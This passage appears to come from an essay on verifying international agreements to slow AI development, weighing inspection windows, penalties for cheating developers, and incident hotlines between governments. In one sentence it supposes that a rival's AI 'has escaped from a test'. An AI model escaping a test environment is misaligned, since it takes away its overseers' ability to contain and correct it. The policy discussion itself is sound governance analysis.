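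However, inspectors would have about three years to catch the cheater in this example before it finished, and its lead would be small at first. If they caught it when it was three months ahead, that lead would be worth only about 8 percent of its expected earnings, so a moderate penalty could outweigh it. A looser rule would also reduce the reward for cheating, because a developer already moving fairly fast has less to gain by going faster. Governments might therefore do better with a modest limit they can check than with an ideal but uncheckable one.

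Governments have made a start on sharing information. Amodei praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident-reporting rules that national and international bodies would use together. A government can learn through a hotline that a rival's AI has escaped from a test, but not that the rival has broken a promise to slow down. Detecting a broken promise would require inspectors inside the other country's data centers, or a technical way to check from outside what its chips are doing.
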